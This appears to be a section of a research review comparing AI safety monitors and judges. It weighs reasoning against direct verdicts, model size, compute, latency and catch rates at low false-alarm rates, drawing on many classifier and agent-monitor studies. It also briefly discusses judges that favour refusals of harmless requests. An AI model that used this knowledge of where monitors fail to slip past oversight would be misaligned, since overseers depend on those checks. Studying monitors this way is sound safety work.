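Overall, the larger direct judge was 10.2 points more accurate than the smaller one. Reasoning and 16 votes together gave the smaller judge only 4.6 points. If a question and its two answers take up 1,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model can read them and write about 3,600 reasoning tokens with the computation the 32-billion-parameter model uses for a direct verdict. That is about 220 tokens for each of the 16 votes, and models trained to reason at length usually write more. The small judge with 16 votes therefore probably used more computation than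 the large direct judge, and was still 5.6 points less accurate.

On mathematics and code, the small judge nearly matched the large direct judge with one chain of reasoning and beat it with 16 votes. On safety, reasoning made the small judge 4.8 points worse. Voting recovered only 0.6 points, which suggests that most of the errors were consistent across samples.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different lengths. Accuracy rose with the limit for all three sizes.

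The results also allow a rough comparison between voting with a small model and using a larger one, when both models reason. Five chains from the 7-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one chain of the same length from the 32-billion-parameter model. On answer pairs from three question sets, the small model's five-chain vote was right 72.4% of the time, and a single verdict from the large model was right 80.7% of the time. The gap was 3.8 points on mathematics and 12.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. This fits the prediction that voting can't supply missing knowledge.

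It matters that judges being compared are trained on the same data, because training can affect scores more than either size or reasoning. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning reward model averaged 84.2% on three benchmarks, while a 70-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 78.8%. Most of the difference came from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small errors and ignores style. The reasoning model scored 85.9% on it and the scalar model 70.9%. But *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that a newer 4-billion-parameter scalar model scored 81.6% on RM-Bench. Most of the gap in *Think Twice* is therefore probably due to the scalar model's training rather than its lack of reasoning.

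### Best-of-8 against best-of-64

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* counts compute as parameters × tokens, the same formula without the constant factor of 2. In the main experiment, one model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final answer. Five of the seven benchmarks are in mathematics, one is in programming, and one is in science.

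Reasoning verifiers chose among 8 answers and direct verifiers among 64. The best combination of methods with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier reached 52.0% accuracy, against 50.6% for a 72-billion-parameter direct verifier. The reasoning verifiers used a similar or smaller amount of total computation.

That total includes writing the answers. In the paper's worked example, a 70-billion-parameter model writes answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier writes 3,000 tokens about each one. Writing eight answers takes 560 trillion units, and verifying them takes 168 trillion. Writing 64 answers would take 4,480 trillion, so most of the saving comes from writing fewer answers. A monitor can't save compute this way, because it has to judge whatever the monitored model does.

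Comparing verifiers that judge the same eight answers is more relevant to monitoring. The table uses the token counts from the worked example and also accounts for reading each answer, which the example omits.

| Verifier | Accuracy of chosen answers | Computation per answer judged |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one chain of reasoning | 48.7% | 28 trillion |
| 72B, direct | 48.2% | 72 trillion |
| 32B, one chain of reasoning | 51.1% | 128 trillion |

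Here the small reasoning verifier matched a direct verifier ten times its size with about 40% of the computation. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and prices are proportional to model size, the small verifier would cost about 1.6 times as much as the large one. The differences in accuracy are also uncertain. The 96% confidence interval for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier choosing among eight answers ran from 47.6% to 55.6%.

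The same paper's results on finding the first error in a mathematical solution look less favorable to reasoning once computation is counted. The 32-billion-parameter models that slightly outperformed the 72-billion-parameter direct model wrote a separate chain of reasoning for each step, and solutions had 7.56 steps on average. For a 1,000-token solution with that many steps, they would use more computation than the direct model if they wrote more than about 165 tokens per step. When the better of them wrote a single chain about the whole solution, its F1 score was 74.5, below the direct model's 78.3.

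Training could also replace a lot of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter direct verifier trained to score mathematical steps reached an F1 of 73.5 in one pass. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without such training scored 54.5 with one chain. It reached 73.7 only when it judged every step separately and voted eight times on each, which takes about 60 chains per solution. An operator with enough labeled examples may therefore do better to train a direct monitor than to use reasoning on every case.

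### Size and reasoning in 2026

Newer small models gain more from reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on JudgeBench, where the judge must often work out which of two answers is correct. Its accuracy was 65.6% with direct verdicts and 84.0% with up to 4,000 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. On a 1,000-token input, 4,000 reasoning tokens from the small model use as much computation as a direct verdict from a 20-billion-parameter model. If GPT-5.6 uses more than 20 billion parameters per token, the small model with reasoning nearly matched GPT-5.6's direct verdicts using less computation.

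However, the small model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for a direct model of the same size. The software cut off the small model's reasoning and forced an answer in 26% to 63% of its judgments, depending on the benchmark.

Subramanian also tested direct judges, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The best one scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, about the same as the small reasoning model. The direct judges improved when GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer for them to compare with. In a test with 16 candidate answers per question, a direct judge called Jev used these reference answers and picked a correct candidate 90.8% of the time, at half a cent per question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning picked a correct one 91.2% of the time, at about eight cents per question. The reference answer added little to Jev's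 cost because the same one was used for all 16 verdicts.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares model sizes and reasoning settings by price, using GPT-5.6 models to judge whether an agent operating a computer was making progress on its task. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement leveled off. On a limited budget, more reasoning on a smaller model often beat less reasoning on a larger one, and cost less. This is close to the choice an operator faces with a monitor, although judging progress is different from judging harm.

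Other results favor larger judges that answer without reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small judges with a limit of either 10 output tokens, enough for little more than a verdict, or 8,192. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time under the 10-token limit, compared with 87.81% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under the longer limit. By the compute formula, Qwen3 also used more computation than Phi-4 whenever it wrote more than 2.5 reasoning tokens per input token. For the same judge, the longer limit helped in some domains and hurt in others.

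Reasoning can also fail on the long sequences where theory suggests it should help most. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that checked an agent's proposed actions before they ran. On retail tasks, one of the settings tested, the model became worse at telling good proposals from bad ones as the proposals got longer, and its performance fell faster when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised the median output from about 124 tokens to 633, so the operator would have paid for about five times as much text and gotten less reliable checks on long proposals. The experiment covers only one model.

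### From mathematics to safety

A verifier can check a mathematical solution by redoing each step. If line 4 doesn't follow from line 3, the solution contains an error regardless of intent, and further reasoning can confirm it. Redoing a calculation can't determine whether a chemistry question is acceptable, because that depends on the policy, who is likely to be asking and what the answer would add to public knowledge.

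*Reasoning Is Not Free* found that reasoning helped Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters most in mathematics and code, while the gains on safety and knowledge were small or negative. In the individual cases it examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something explicitly and changed little when the better answer was obvious. Reasoning made judgments worse when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

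In RewardBench's safety pairs, the better answer is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a helpful reply to a request that only sounds dangerous. A judge that keeps thinking of possible misuse could prefer the refusal even when the request is harmless.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, on 300 RewardBench pairs. It was right on 95.6% of the mathematics and code pairs but only 73.3% of the safety pairs. On the full benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, with one critique, scored 83.8% on mathematics and code and 88.0% on safety. With eight votes, the filter raised accuracy on mathematics and code from 85.4% to 89.5% but lowered it on safety from 89.3% to 88.5%.

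Answer keys also make mathematics and other factual questions easier to judge. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answers to such questions, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Without the answers, voting 32 times raised it only to 60.4%. A safety monitor can receive a written policy and some decided examples, but it usually has no correct answer to compare a new case with.

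Even so, the benefit of reasoning may extend beyond mathematics. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* also tested questions in economics, engineering and law, where the 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier did better on average than the direct verifiers, though each question still had one correct option. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped reward models choose between answers to Chinese legal tasks, which can require applying written rules to particular facts. A monitor that applies a detailed policy does similar work, so it may gain more from reasoning than one that relies on a general sense of what is harmful. Reasoning may also help a monitor trace which folder a command will delete, since that task is even more like checking a proof.

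## Safety classifiers and agent monitors on fixed test sets

Since 2025, several groups have trained safety classifiers to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They test these classifiers on labeled chat messages and usually report F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. The training data and method often affect the score more than reasoning or model size does.

### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

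Many later papers compare their classifiers with *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025; this is Yue Liu, not the Liu of the DeepSeek-GRM work). Its training data came from four public datasets that had labels but no explanations. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write reasoning that leads to those labels. This produced 127,544 training examples, with an average of 3.6 reasoning steps each. Because GPT-4o was given the correct labels, its reasoning justifies a verdict and may not show how to reach one.

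The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write this kind of reasoning before labeling whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. Na's classifiers give the same three labels.

A second training stage focused on hard cases. The researchers sampled several outputs for each training example and kept the examples where some outputs were right and others wrong. They paired a right output with a wrong one and trained the model to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. They gave up to 20% more weight to pairs from examples the model usually got wrong, and up to 20% less to pairs from easier examples.

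The finished classifiers averaged 81.75 at 1 billion parameters, 82.50 at 3 billion and 84.09 at 8 billion over the three tasks, which use 13 test sets. Making the classifier eight times larger therefore raised the average by 2.3 points.

### A weak baseline

The researchers also trained models of the same sizes on labels alone to measure what reasoning contributed. The table gives average F1 from that experiment.

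| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning, then hard cases | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

On these figures, training on reasoning adds between 6 and 16 points, far more than size does. But the label-only models get worse as they get larger, which is suspicious. The 8-billion-parameter one scored only 56.6 at recognizing refusals, the easiest of the three tasks, compared with 87.7 when trained on just one of the four datasets. More data should not lower the score that much, so something probably went wrong in the label-only training.

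Na repeated the comparison at 1 billion parameters with the same Llama model and the same examples. Over three runs each, the classifier averaged 81.42 with labels only and 81.35 with reasoning. Na's label-only score is almost 7 points higher than the GuardReasoner paper's, and that difference accounts for nearly all of reasoning's apparent advantage at that size.

Na also trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs labels without generating words. It averaged 82.90, while the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05 under Na's scoring. The encoder has a newer design and different pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But a small model can score in the low 80s on these test sets without reasoning.

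Mistakes in the test labels may hide some real differences. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label. After the corrections, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. Rechecking only GuardReasoner's apparent errors favors GuardReasoner, and the annotators could see its explanations, so the new score is probably too high. Still, if even a fraction of those corrections are right, label errors affect the score by more than the one- or two-point gaps between most of these classifiers.

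### The training loss can reverse the result

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) suggests one reason reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token in the output, so if a one-word label follows dozens of reasoning tokens, the model learns mostly to imitate the reasoning and only a little to get the label right.

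The ARBITER classifier generates an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is harmful, and then compares the two, using at most 88 tokens in total. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the average errors in the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, each averaged separately. The label has ten times the weight of the reasoning.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows the average of the nine resulting F1 scores for harmful prompts.

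| Output before the label | Ordinary loss | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3 | not tested |
| Free-form reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, free-form reasoning lowered F1 in all nine tests. With the separate losses, ARBITER beat the direct classifier by 1.6 points on average. But the direct classifier lists the phrases that make a prompt harmful as well as giving a label, so it might also have improved with separate losses. This wasn't tested, so the 1.6 points could come from the loss rather than the reasoning.

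ARBITER's verdicts also don't always follow from its reasoning. Two annotators read 200 examples and found that in about 15% of them, ARBITER's comparison of the two arguments disagreed with its final label. The 40-token limit may have cut some comparisons short.

### Longer reasoning and unfamiliar policies

The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from tests on policies that the classifier did not see in training. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a public safety dataset, with and without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They filtered out reasoning that was repetitive or too long, or that mentioned the correct label DeepSeek-R1 had been given.

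The test sets were standard safety benchmarks and two collections with custom policies. One collection includes rules such as a ban on tax advice. The other describes settings where normal safety rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a legal service that needs graphic descriptions. The table gives the classifiers' average F1.

| Classifier | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
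|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning, full dataset | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained both ways, direct verdict | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard benchmarks, reasoning added 0.9 points. On custom policies it added 3.3 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the collection with unusual settings, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2. The Llama model scored 82.2 on that collection before any safety training, so training on labels alone had not helped it apply a new policy. The label-only classifier may have learned the training policy so well that it gave too little weight to the new one.

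Longer reasoning helped only with custom policies. Full reasoning averaged about 300 tokens and the one-sentence version about 15, but both scored the same on the standard benchmarks. On custom policies, the one-sentence version produced only about a quarter of the gain from full reasoning.

Better training data made up for much of the missing length. Adding dialogues in which the system's instructions list allowed and forbidden topics raised the one-sentence classifier's score on custom policies from 85.4 to 87.6, slightly above the 87.1 that the full-length classifier reached without this data.

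Reasoning classifiers also learned from few examples. A classifier trained on 5,000 examples matched the one trained on the full dataset, and one trained on 500 came within 1.5 points on both kinds of test. The main results don't include a label-only classifier trained on equally small samples, so they don't show how much of this efficiency comes from reasoning. Na's label-only encoder also did nearly as well with less data. Trained on a quarter of the GuardReasoner data, or about 32,000 examples, it scored 81.43, which is 1.5 points below its score with all of the data.

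The case for a reasoning classifier is therefore stronger for an operator who changes policies often, or has only a few hundred labeled cases, than for an operator with a fixed policy and plenty of labels. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How much delay reasoning adds

In the tests by Sreedhar and colleagues, the direct classifier took 19 milliseconds per example. One sentence of reasoning raised this by 34.9%, to about 26 milliseconds, and unrestricted reasoning raised it by 170.7%, to about 51 milliseconds.

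Other papers report a much larger difference. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, with a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner that also handles images. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, and the reasoning classifier took 10.1 seconds, about 150 times as long.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure time. Three papers timed the text-only GuardReasoner with 8 billion parameters, which wrote 260 to 290 tokens per case in all three. Its developers measured 36 milliseconds per query, using software designed to serve many requests together. *RealGuard* reports 792 milliseconds with eight inputs at a time. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports 4,408 milliseconds on the same type of chip that GuardReasoner's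 developers used.

The lowest figure is probably the server's total time divided by the number of requests, which is close to what an operator pays for. The highest is closer to how long one user would wait. The developers found that reasoning multiplied the time per query by only 2.6, from 14 to 36 milliseconds. A reasoning classifier could therefore cost three times as much to run as a direct one but make each user wait many times longer.

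ResponseGuard was also slightly more accurate on replies, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6 for the reasoning classifier. It scored lower on requests, 75.9 against 78.7. Most of that gap came from two test sets with images, and the difference on text requests was one point. Both classifiers were trained on the same data but started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

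A fast direct classifier can also check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence and stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, typically after 7% of the text. At the same threshold, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which would make it unusable in most products. Raising the threshold would reduce these interruptions but let more harmful text through.

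### Reasoning without writing

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without making the classifier write anything. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state directly into the next step instead of writing a word and reading it back. Each step takes about as much compute as writing one token, but the state can carry much more information than a single word.

RealGuard and CoLaGuard, the classifier from Sai and colleagues, are both trained first with written reasoning, which is gradually replaced with internal steps until the classifier can label an input without writing any reasoning. CoLaGuard always takes six internal steps, while RealGuard determines when to stop, and its largest version averages 1.6 steps.

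The table compares RealGuard with GuardReasoner, using the timings from the *RealGuard* paper.

| Size | GuardReasoner F1 | RealGuard F1 | GuardReasoner delay | RealGuard delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.7 | 82.9 | 425 ms | 27 ms |
| 3B | 82.5 | 84.3 | 622 ms | 49 ms |
| 8B | 84.0 | 84.9 | 792 ms | 57 ms |

The largest gain at 8 billion parameters was on harmful requests, where F1 rose from 80.98 to 82.82. RealGuard with 3 billion parameters was slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner with 8 billion. At 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy almost exactly (83.78 to 83.77) and cut the delay from 4,408 to 342 milliseconds.

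Direct classifiers with different training data do about as well. In the same *RealGuard* tests, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters took 64 milliseconds and scored 84.5 with its labels mapped loosely and 82.8 with them mapped strictly. That 1.7-point difference is larger than the effect of latent reasoning on GuardReasoner's score at the same size.

A human reviewer can't read the classifier's internal steps, so RealGuard has a second small model that writes an explanation on request, using the conversation and the classifier's internal states. For the largest classifier, a 27-billion-parameter judge found 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and it still accepted 83.8% when the second model saw only the conversation. The second model can therefore write most of its acceptable explanations from the conversation alone, so they are not a reliable record of how the classifier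 reached its verdict.

### Training on reasoning or reasoning at use

A classifier could benefit from learning to reason even if it never reasons in deployment, because it can learn from written reasoning which features of a case matter. If most of the benefit comes this way, an operator can spend compute on reasoning only during training and have the classifier give direct verdicts afterward.

The clearest evidence for this comes from a classifier that Sreedhar and colleagues trained to give verdicts with or without reasoning. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and a marker at the start of the input set which kind of output it gave. On standard benchmarks it scored 84.7 with direct verdicts and 84.6 with reasoning, while the label-only classifier scored 83.2, so the improvement came from training rather than from reasoning at use. On custom policies, training on both kinds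 of output raised the direct score by 1.0 point, and reasoning at use added another 1.3.

*RealGuard* includes a similar experiment that trained the finished GuardReasoner models further in different ways. The table gives average F1 from single runs.

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Direct verdicts | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| More written reasoning | 82.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
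| Latent reasoning | 82.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

Models trained to reason lost at most one point when they stopped writing out their reasoning, and the middle-sized one gained half a point. At 1 billion parameters, even the training on reasoning seems to have added little, since Na reached 81.4 from the same base model using only labels.

CoLaGuard's results, by contrast, suggest that the classifier's internal steps improve its performance. When Sai and colleagues reduced the steps in the trained classifier from six to zero, F1 fell from 83.8 to 80.9. It was 82.4 with four steps and 82.3 with two. However, the classifier had been trained to give its verdict only after all six steps, so part of the loss may come from stopping it early, which never happened in training. A model trained from the start to answer with zero steps might lose less.

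Na also fitted a simple probe to a reasoning classifier's internal state just before the verdict. The probe gave almost the same probability of harm near the start of the reasoning as it did at the end. When Na sampled the reasoning repeatedly and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the reasoning starts.

The probe and the equal accuracy of the two classifiers that Na trained on the same data are better evidence for this than stable verdicts, which a model that reasons well would also produce. The 5% figure also means that voting can change few verdicts on these test sets.

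### A small reasoning classifier against a larger direct one

None of these studies compared a small reasoning classifier with a larger one that answers directly at the same budget, but two report enough data for a rough comparison.

In the GuardReasoner measurements, the 1-billion-parameter model with reasoning took 27 milliseconds per query, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained only on labels took 14. The formula 2 × parameters × tokens predicts that the smaller model would be faster for any input longer than about 50 tokens. This fits the earlier finding that the formula underestimates how long models take to generate output, especially small ones.

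The label-only model in that test was the one with suspiciously low accuracy, so other direct classifiers of similar size better indicate what accuracy an operator could expect. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter direct classifier, scored 81.7 in the *RealGuard* tests, the same as the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner retrained for direct verdicts scored 83.0. The larger direct model therefore matched or slightly exceeded the small reasoning model's accuracy with about half the server time.

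Islam and colleagues also trained ARBITER on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It averaged 75.6 over the same nine tests. The 8-billion-parameter direct classifier averaged 78.3 and scored higher on six of the nine, even though it used the ordinary loss. The two did not use equal compute, since the small model would do about half as much arithmetic on a 300-token input. But the 8-billion-parameter ARBITER took ten times as long as a direct classifier (664 milliseconds against 67), and shrinking it to 3 billion parameters would remove only a small part of the extra time.

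Size mattered most when the test data differed from the training data. The 3-billion-parameter ARBITER trained on real chatbot conversations scored 78.8 on other conversations of the same kind and 60.2 on a dataset with a different safety policy. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 82.2 and 80.1. The smaller model's large drop comes from a single training setup and may be partly chance, but an operator who expects new kinds of harmful requests should check for a similar drop before choosing the smaller model.

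OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard show much less benefit from size. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter models score almost the same. They use similar numbers of parameters on each token, but the larger one can store far more knowledge. Either the benchmarks rarely require that knowledge, or the written policy supplies enough of it.

### From chat messages to agent transcripts

Most of these test sets contain single requests and replies. Na's encoder matched GuardReasoner with 1 billion parameters while reading only the first 512 tokens of each case, which suggests that the decisive content is usually short or comes early. Good results on such cases don't show that a classifier can follow an agent's transcript, where a late step may depend on a much earlier one.

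Reasoning also adds relatively little to the computation and money spent on long inputs. Writing 260 tokens of reasoning, about as many as GuardReasoner writes, adds 13% to the computation for a 2,000-token transcript, or 65% to the price if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

Na expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps, when rules combine, or when the classifier must look something up. Agent monitors often face such cases. For example, a rule might let an agent delete branches it created, unless someone else has since added work to them. The closest evidence from safety classifiers is the custom-policy results, where full-length reasoning did help.

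The direct evidence from agents is mixed. In the computer-use tests described earlier, more reasoning on a small judge often worked better, but those judges assessed progress rather than harm. In the study of checks on long proposals, reasoning made the checks less reliable, but the study did not test whether a larger direct monitor would have done better for the same money.

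## Catch rates when few false alarms are allowed

Suppose a chatbot handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful ones, reviewers will open about 100 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. An operator with this much traffic needs a monitor that still catches harm at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

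### Apple's comparison of reasoning and direct verdicts

Chegini and colleagues at Apple measured how reasoning changes the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate on two tasks. In safety classification, the model judges whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply is safe. In hallucination detection, it judges whether a reference text supports an answer to a question.

The researchers tested general Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three models trained to reason, and classifiers fine-tuned for each task. The safety classifier was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the GuardReasoner data. The hallucination detectors, called Lynx, have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model judged the same cases with and without reasoning. To turn reasoning off in the models that reason by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section.

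Each case's score is the probability that the model's next word is "Unsafe", and each test set has its own thresholds. The table shows average results for the fine-tuned safety classifier.

| Measure | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Catch rate at 5% false alarms | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Catch rate at 3% false alarms | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Catch rate at 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 13.8% |
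| Catch rate at 0.1% false alarms | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost 4 points, but at a 1% false alarm rate it cut the catch rate to about a third of the direct classifier's. At that setting, each classifier would raise 10,000 false alarms among the million exchanges. The direct classifier would catch 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so reviewers would open 250 harmless exchanges per catch. The reasoning classifier would catch about 14, raising that number to about 725. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier would catch 77 but raise about 153,000 false alarms.

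Reasoning can still reduce false alarms when the operator doesn't change the threshold, as it does in Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code. In the Apple tests, the general 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples when it answered directly. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms. Problems arise when too many false alarms remain and the operator raises the threshold to remove them.

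### How reasoning makes errors look certain

The researchers tracked the score during reasoning by stopping after each token and measuring the probability of "Unsafe". In one example, the general Llama model's probability of "Unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% by the end.

The average probability across all false alarms rose in the same way in every model and task plotted. Some rise was inevitable, since this average includes only cases that ended in a wrong flag. The overall spread of scores is better evidence. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier scored most cases below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether its verdict was right or wrong. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to be less confident.

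Raising the threshold works only if false alarms tend to score lower than real catches. At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier flagged 76.9% of harmful cases and 15.3% of harmless ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% means removing about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If the scores of flagged cases didn't help distinguish false alarms from real catches, this would remove the same share of real catches and leave a catch rate of about 5%. The measured catch rate was 13.8%, which is only somewhat better.

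On the XSTest test set, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of harmful replies at the default threshold. It caught none when false alarms were limited to 1%, because more than 1% of the harmless replies scored at least as high as every harmful one. The direct classifier caught 78.2% at the same limit.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this. As Na points out, the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling leaves the order unchanged.

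Fine-tuning may have made the problem worse. At 1% false alarms, the general Llama model caught 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the catch rate with reasoning to 13.8% and raised the rate without it to 40.0%. The reasoning in the GuardReasoner data always supports a known label, so the classifier may have learned to defend a verdict without expressing doubt. Fine-tuning doesn't always lower the catch rate with reasoning, though. For hallucination detection, the 8-billion-parameter Lynx beat its base model at 1% false alarms both with and without reasoning.

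*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence about where the certainty comes from. The researchers had three Qwen3 models moderate content and sampled 64 outputs per message. In 94.6% to 99.8% of outputs, depending on the model, the verdict had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another message that had led to the opposite verdict, the verdict flipped in at least 92% of cases, and the model was again almost certain. The verdict word therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning before it.

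This can be consistent with Na's finding that a classifier's verdict is usually fixed before the reasoning starts, if the model leans toward a verdict early, writes reasoning that supports it, and then copies the conclusion. The final probability then measures how clearly the reasoning states a conclusion, and the model's initial doubt no longer affects it.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation on a model that answers questions about images. They measured how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. When the researchers blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer, the score rose to 0.475. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only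 to 0.210. Most of the loss on that test therefore occurred because the answer appeared in the reasoning.

### When reasoning still catches more

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning helped even at a 1% false-alarm rate. QwQ-32B, one of the three models trained to reason, caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false-alarm rate there, which was only 2.4% at the default threshold. Reaching 1% therefore requires removing only a little over half of the false alarms.

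Reasoning also did better on hallucination detection as a whole, relative to direct verdicts, than it did on safety classification. At 1% false alarms, QwQ-32B's average catch rate on hallucinations was 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% with direct verdicts, but the two were almost equal at 3% and reasoning was ahead at 5%. On safety classification, direct verdicts still led by 19 points at 5%. Checking an answer against a reference text takes more steps than labeling a chat message, and is probably closer to checking an agent's action against its instructions. But the Apple tests did not include agent transcripts, so which pattern an agent monitor would follow is uncertain.

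Before paying for reasoning, an operator can check the reasoning monitor's false-alarm rate at its default threshold. If the rate is already close to the limit, the monitor's extra accuracy is usable. If the rate is ten times the limit, most of the extra catches will probably disappear when the operator raises the threshold.

### Averaging, prompting and stated confidence

The simplest remedy is to run the monitor in both modes and average the two scores. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of hallucinations at a 1% false alarm rate, more than either mode alone. It also matched or beat the better mode on the other hallucination tests.

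On safety classification, averaging was less useful. The table gives catch rates at 1% false alarms for the general models.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

The average beat the direct score by at most 1.3 points and fell 3.1 points short of it for the largest model. Averaging requires all the reasoning tokens plus a direct verdict, so an operator who cares only about the catch rate at 1% false alarms would pay for reasoning and catch almost nothing extra. Averaging makes more sense when the same monitor must also be accurate at its default threshold, or when reasoning helps on some kinds of input.

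Another remedy changes only the prompt, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. When the prompt required 90% certainty, QwQ-32B's catch rate with reasoning on the ToxicChat test set rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. This adds almost nothing to the cost, but direct verdicts still did better overall.

Many monitors, including the one from Storf and colleagues, write down a score instead. In the Apple tests, QwQ-32B also stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. At 1% false alarms, the stated numbers caught 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Under the same prompts, the probability of the verdict word caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Reasoning therefore raised the catch rate for stated confidence, but word probability without reasoning caught about twice as much as stated confidence with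 it.

Monitors that stated their scores as numbers caught nothing on four of the nine safety test sets with reasoning and on five without it, probably because models state only a few different scores. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that most of the confidence figures reasoning models state lie between 90% and 100%. If hundreds of cases share a score of 95, a threshold must flag all of them or none.

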